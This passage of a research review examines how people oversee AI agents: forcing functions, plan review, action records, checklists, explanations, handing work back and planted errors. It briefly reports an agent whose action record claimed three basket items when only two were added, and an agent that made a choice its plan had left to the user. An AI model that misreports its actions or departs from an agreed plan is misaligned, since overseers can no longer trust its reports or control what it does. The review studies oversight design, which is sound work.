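Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others. The benefit was smaller for the whole task, which included picking a replacement. There, people followed wrong advice 26 per cent of the time when forced to think and 30 per cent when not, a difference that could be due to chance.

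Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals, even though people caught more of the AI's mistakes. They must therefore have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. If so, forcing gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right, and it would improve accuracy overall only if

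0.19 × p > 0.05 × (1 − p)

which means when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and may be chance. But a decent calendar agent makes far fewer errors than that, so forcing a manager to reconsider every meeting could easily do more harm than good. With 20 meetings a week, a 30-second wait for each would also cost her ten minutes.

Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of completely correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. The rise among the rest, from 3 to 6 per cent, was not significant. The researchers worry that forcing functions mainly help people who already think carefully. That concern seems overstated for the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, where the share rose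 by similar amounts in both groups, from 8 to 29 per cent among people high in the trait and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest.

People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found hardest. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this trade-off, because thinking takes effort, which people tend to avoid. Surprisingly, only people who enjoy mental effort liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones. Perhaps they trusted the AI less because they had caught more of its mistakes.

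People may stop using a product they dislike. Riva, a researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, thinks that doctors and lawyers may put up with extra steps when the stakes are high, but that people usually abandon demanding systems when making routine decisions. Most calendar decisions are routine, so people may also abandon a scheduling assistant that demands too much of them.

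### Questions about an AI's plan

Newer experiments are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, a language model had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

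People asked to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people asked to imagine a step failing accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who simply clicked "Proceed". Participants found the question about a failing step more helpful, so people's opinion of a forcing question is a poor guide to whether it works.

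Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is doubtful. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who had looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. The two analyses gave opposite results, so the safest conclusion is that the questions made no reliable difference.

The timing of the questions may be part of the reason. Participants saw them only after reading the plan and draft and rating how ready they were. The flight-planning studies suggest that an early recommendation shapes how people see the whole problem, and a later question may come too late to undo that.

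Researchers have also tried holding back part of the AI's reasoning so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting short texts. On these tasks, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions make automation bias worse.

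For logistics, a forced pause may work better before the agent proposes anything. Asking a manager for her two priorities before Today opens would resemble the "update" design in the meal experiment. This would take her about a minute a day and could be worthwhile even if the agent never made a mistake, because she would still have formed her own view. But she might type the same two priorities every morning without thinking. Nobody seems to have tested this with an office agent.

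### Training and general warnings

A firm could instead tell its staff about over-reliance and trust them to guard against it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly takes this approach. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output ("automation bias" in the article). Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. An agent that arranges one manager's meetings would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assigns work according to employees' behaviour might.

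There is little evidence that just knowing about automation bias helps people avoid it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent it. Buçinca and colleagues report that, in medicine, making doctors think at the moment of decision has improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases. Summer Yue trusted her inbox agent too much even though she works on AI safety.

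Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment is more hopeful. Students did almost as well with a computer as without one, after being told that it would miss some collisions. But every student with a computer got this warning, so the experiment can't show that the warning made the difference. The warning was also specific about what kind of failure to look for.

Specific feedback may be more useful than a general warning. The programmers who caught more silent defects in the second round had just seen how their own solutions had performed. An employer could do something similar by showing staff real mistakes from their own calendars, such as a meeting rescheduled to after its deadline, along with the check that would have revealed each one.

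## Does showing the plan, or handing work back, help people catch errors?

A manager has to see both a meeting's deadline and its new time to notice that it has been moved too late. Some designers therefore show users more of what an agent plans to do and has done. Others give users part of the work, so that they know enough to recognise a mistake.

### Planning together

*Magentic-UI* describes a Microsoft prototype agent that shows its plan before it acts. If the request seems unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then lists its steps in plain language, and the user can edit them, ask for changes in a message, or request a new plan. The agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. While it works, the user can watch its browser, pause it and take over.

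The designers hope that a plan will reveal a misunderstanding before the agent spends an hour on the wrong job. The user may also know something the agent doesn't. For example, an agent told to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one.

Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a cooking site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Nine found the system easy to use, but only five wanted to use it often. Many edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences, so seeing a plan may help people form a view. One participant was "generally quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them.

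The researchers also replaced the user with a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. The agent's success rate on a set of difficult questions rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. This shows that good advice helps the agent, but it doesn't show that a real user would spot a bad plan.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* seems to describe the same 12 sessions. It reports that, of 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, 16 ended with a wrong result, including ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Users could hardly have learned about the problem from a plan, because the agent discovered that the price was missing only when it searched for it. Everyone had the same planning screen, so the study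 can't show whether people would have missed more errors without it.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, built into a document editor for scientists, that lets people divide a plan between themselves and an AI agent. The agent offers several plans, and the scientist picks one, edits it and assigns each step to herself or the agent. The agent stops and waits when it reaches a step assigned to her. She can also correct the output of a step before the next one begins, for example by deleting irrelevant papers, so that a mistake doesn't carry forward.

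Sixteen researchers used this system and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They found the new system easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat window), but not easier to use or more useful. With the new system, they spent 15 per cent of the session correcting the agent's output and 34 per cent just reading it, compared with 3 per cent and 54 per cent in the chat window. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active engagement. That seems plausible, but they didn't count errors, so participants may also have been reading less carefully.

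In the laboratory, most participants gave the agent nearly every step, including those the system had assigned to them. Some were curious about what it would do, and others felt short of time. Seven participants then used the system for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions and close reading. This is a rare case of people taking back judgement as they got to know an agent. However, they were volunteers working on research ideas they cared about, and few people care as much about logistics such as choosing a meeting time.

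Joint planning also depends on the agent following its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This saves time and is reasonable if the agent rarely departs from its plans. But in the Japan trip experiment, the agent made a choice that its plan had left to the user, and anyone who stopped checking after reading the plan would have missed it.

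### Records of what the agent did

A user can find such departures by reading a record of the agent's actions, but participants in the aquarium study found the records wordy and repetitive. The records could also be wrong. In one pizza order, the record listed three items added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

The researchers behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* then tried shorter summaries. They showed 12 people tasks that the agent had finished and asked whether its answers were right. Each person used all three designs:

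- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Linked text:** a short account of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Checklist:** the requirements that the answer had to meet, and the assumptions that the agent had made.

When the answer was wrong, people recognised this 9 times out of 23 with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may help explain the flowchart's result, since a flowchart shows little except the process.

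For the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't settled it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on an item led to the relevant passage or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

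| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts calculated from the published averages show that people with the checklist caught no more wrong answers than people with the ordinary record. Their accuracy was higher only because they accepted all 24 correct answers, while people with the ordinary record rejected two.

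With so few people, the 41 seconds saved in catching an error could be due to chance. The evidence for the rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger, but the rise has a likely cause. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. A real agent that had misread the date of a client meeting would probably also put a green tick next to "arrives before the meeting".

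### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People are more likely to check an AI's answer when checking takes little effort, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Earlier experiments had mostly found that explaining an AI's answer didn't make people rely on it less when it was wrong. The researchers noticed that in many of those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than redoing the work.

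In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not change over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when right answers earned more money. The effect of money suggests that participants in the trip experiment, who earned 5p for a correct result, might have checked more carefully for a larger bonus.

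The same reasoning applies to a proposed itinerary. In the earlier flight example, a check that caught four mistakes in five was worth 9.6 minutes. If the manager can check the flight only by repeating a 15-minute search, she is better off accepting it unchecked. If the agent shows her the four best flights side by side, next to the client's invitation, she might need only two minutes, so the check would be worth making. A paragraph about why the chosen flight "best fits your schedule" wouldn't help, because she would have to repeat the search to verify it.

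An explanation can also make a check quicker but less effective. Suppose the agent has misread the date of the client meeting and used the wrong date throughout its comparison. If the manager sees only the comparison and not the invitation, her two-minute check might catch one mistake in ten. With the same error rate and the same loss per mistake, it would then be worth

0.02 × 0.1 × 600 = 1.2 minutes

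which is less than it takes. This may be the main difference between itineraries and mazes. Anyone can trace a route through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit, but an itinerary can be perfectly consistent and still be for the wrong day.

The theory also assumes that people know roughly what they stand to lose. A user whose agent makes errors she doesn't notice will underestimate the benefit of checking, so she may not check even when it is easy.

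### Doubts and objections

An agent could save its user effort by marking uncertain results. Suppose it arranges 100 meetings for a manager and gets four wrong, each of which would waste an hour. It marks ten meetings as uncertain, including three of the four mistakes. Checking a meeting takes the manager a minute and gives her an 80% chance of catching any mistake. If she checks only the marked meetings, she saves 144 minutes on average and spends ten, a net gain of 134 minutes. If she checks all 100, she saves 192 minutes on average but spends 100, a net gain of 92. Checking only the marked meetings is therefore 42 minutes better, provided the agent marks its mistakes that accurately.

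There is little evidence on whether such marks work with agents. The yellow question marks in the checklist study come closest to a test, but the researchers tested them together with the ticks, crosses and links, so their separate effect is unknown. One participant in the comparison of summaries liked the checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The meal experiment isn't encouraging, because one of its two ordinary designs showed people when the AI was unsure, and people using those designs still followed most of its wrong suggestions.

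A designer can attach an objection to everything an agent suggests, rather than rely on the agent to flag its own uncertainty. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call these objections provocations in *It makes you think*. They had 24 people draw up shortlists, a task like choosing which job applicants to interview. An AI system suggested criteria, scored the candidates and ranked them. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other also saw a comment of up to two sentences on the limits, risks or biases of each criterion.

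Drosos and colleagues found that the comments could make people think more critically about the criteria and their own reasoning. The effect depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much people knew about it, how responsible they felt, and whether they could act on the comment. These findings are qualitative, as the study focused mainly on how people experienced the comments, and its sample of 24 is too small to measure much else. In the larger experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about an AI's plan did not reliably change how many errors people caught.

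Ranking candidates resembles ranking email. An agent that puts messages from senior people first could add, "This may bury urgent questions from trainees," and a manager could then change the rule. A comment like "Importance is subjective" would be too vague for her to act on. Even good comments would probably lose their effect if one appeared beside every message, as the security warnings did when people saw them repeatedly.

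### Handing work back

All these features depend on the user looking. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried to restore people's attention by making them do the job again. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the routine's failures. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes as a matter of course, a second did so because they had been monitoring poorly, and a third never did. When the routine resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures.

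Ten minutes is a short time to give up for better monitoring, but only about 40 minutes of the simulation remained, so nobody knows how long the benefit would have lasted. Switching between manual and automated work doesn't seem to do much harm. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, alternated the two every ten minutes for 18 people and found no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual control. With six people for each automated task, the study could have missed a moderate loss.

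Asking users to decide when to switch between automated and manual work may be a mistake. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues let some participants press a button to automate a steering task for ten seconds at a time. Other participants got the same schedule of automation without choosing it. Those with the button did worse on a separate resource-management task and reported a higher workload. Ten-second periods of automation are very different from a working week, but the result is a reason to schedule manual sessions in advance rather than ask busy managers to decide when to do them.

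A manager could, for instance, arrange one day's meetings by hand every month, which would take 24 minutes for four meetings at six minutes each. She might relearn that the finance director is away on Fridays, and so recognise a bad slot when the agent next proposes one. A checklist wouldn't help her do that if neither she nor the agent knew about the Fridays. Nobody seems to have tested routine returns to manual work with an AI agent. Feng and colleagues came closest by letting people keep some steps, but they didn't measure whether this made anyone better at checking the rest.

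### Planted errors

An employer could also plant errors for users to find, to make them more alert. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure how many its testers would block, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors for a similar purpose. Neither tested whether this improves people's checking.

The simulator experiments give mixed support for planting errors. People stayed alert when the automation's reliability kept changing, which suggests that running into failures helps. But in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation steadily missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes monitored no better than people whose automation missed two. Planting errors at a steady rate may therefore do little, and bursts at unpredictable times might work better. Telling people what they missed probably helps too, as it seemed to for the programmers who caught more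 silent defects after feedback.

Planted errors have another use that doesn't depend on alertness. They can help a user work out how often her agent is really wrong. The user in the earlier example stopped checking because she noticed too few errors and put the rate at 2 per cent. If her employer planted ten errors and she caught four, she could correct her estimate:

2% ÷ 0.4 = 5%

At that rate, a one-minute check is once again worth making. The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. A call scheduled for three in the morning is too easy to spot, and would make her think she misses fewer errors than she does. Ten errors are also too few to measure one person's catch rate. Someone who catches four of them could have a true rate between about 12 and 74 per cent, so an employer would need to pool results across many users.

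Planting errors could also backfire, because a manager who knows that some of her calendar entries are deliberately wrong may start rearranging correct ones.

### Stating priorities before the agent plans

A manager who hasn't worked out what she wants from a trip has little to judge an itinerary by. Asking for her priorities before the agent starts would give her a standard of her own. She might write that she wants to arrive the night before, stay near the client's office and have at least an hour for any connection. A 40-minute connection in Frankfurt would then break her rule. The agent could also turn her rules into a checklist, so that it covers what she cares about, though she would still need to check that the agent had ticked the items correctly.

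Researchers have come closest to testing a fixed question about priorities in *Magentic-UI*, where the agent can ask users questions before it plans. Participants liked the questions, and five of the 12 wanted more. One suggested that an agent recommending restaurants should first ask about budget and diet. But this agent asks only when it judges a request unclear. In the aquarium task, it often assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent had raised it. A fixed question would be asked whether or not the agent detected that information was missing.

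However, people can't state every preference in advance. The three participants who noticed that aquarium ticket prices varied by day each wanted to calculate the cost differently, one using the average price, one the highest and one the weekend rate. They could hardly have specified this before they knew that prices varied. The manager should therefore be able to revise her priorities after seeing some options, although she may then find it hard to tell whether she has learned something about what she wants or is just accepting the agent's plan.

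Asking users to state their priorities before they see the agent's plan is still only a proposal. To test it, researchers could ask everyone for their travel priorities a week before the experiment. On the day, half would state them again before seeing the agent's itinerary, and the other half would go straight to the itinerary. Each itinerary would break one priority the traveller had named, so the researchers could count how many people in each group objected.

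### The features compared

| Feature | Intended effect | Best evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | Correct misunderstandings before the agent acts | Tested with agents. Feng and colleagues found it easier to steer than chat, but didn't count errors | Takes effort, and users in the 2025 experiment spoiled some sound plans |
| Records of actions | Let users trace a mistake | Tested with an agent. A checklist caught no more wrong answers than the ordinary record | Long to read; the checklist seemed to raise misplaced confidence |
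| Explanations | Make checking cheaper than redoing the task | Tested with a simulated AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance on hard mazes | May repeat the agent's mistake |
| Stated uncertainty | Direct checks to likely errors | Tested with an agent only as part of the checklist | Unmarked errors may get less attention |
| Critical comments | Make users question a suggestion | Tested with AI suggestions. Drosos and colleagues found more critical thinking among 24 people, but no count of errors caught | More to read, and people may tune them out |
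| Approval prompts | Let users stop a bad action | Tested with agents. Yan's participants blocked 60 per cent of unrequested actions, but Anthropic's testers blocked only 14 per cent of dangerous commands | Interruptions and habitual approval |
| Forcing functions | Make users think before accepting | Tested with AI advice and plans. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance on meal advice, but Ghosh and colleagues found no reliable benefit for plans | Time, and users dislike some designs |
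| Return to manual control | Restore attention and knowledge of the task | Tested in flight simulations only. Parasuraman and colleagues found better monitoring after ten minutes | Time, and a higher workload if users choose when to switch |
| Planted errors | Keep users alert and measure what they miss | Used with an agent to measure checking, but only proposed as a way to improve it | Surveillance, and errors that someone must reverse |
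| Stating priorities first | Give users their own standard | Only proposed, though users of a Microsoft prototype liked its questions before planning | About a minute each time, and people can't foresee every preference |
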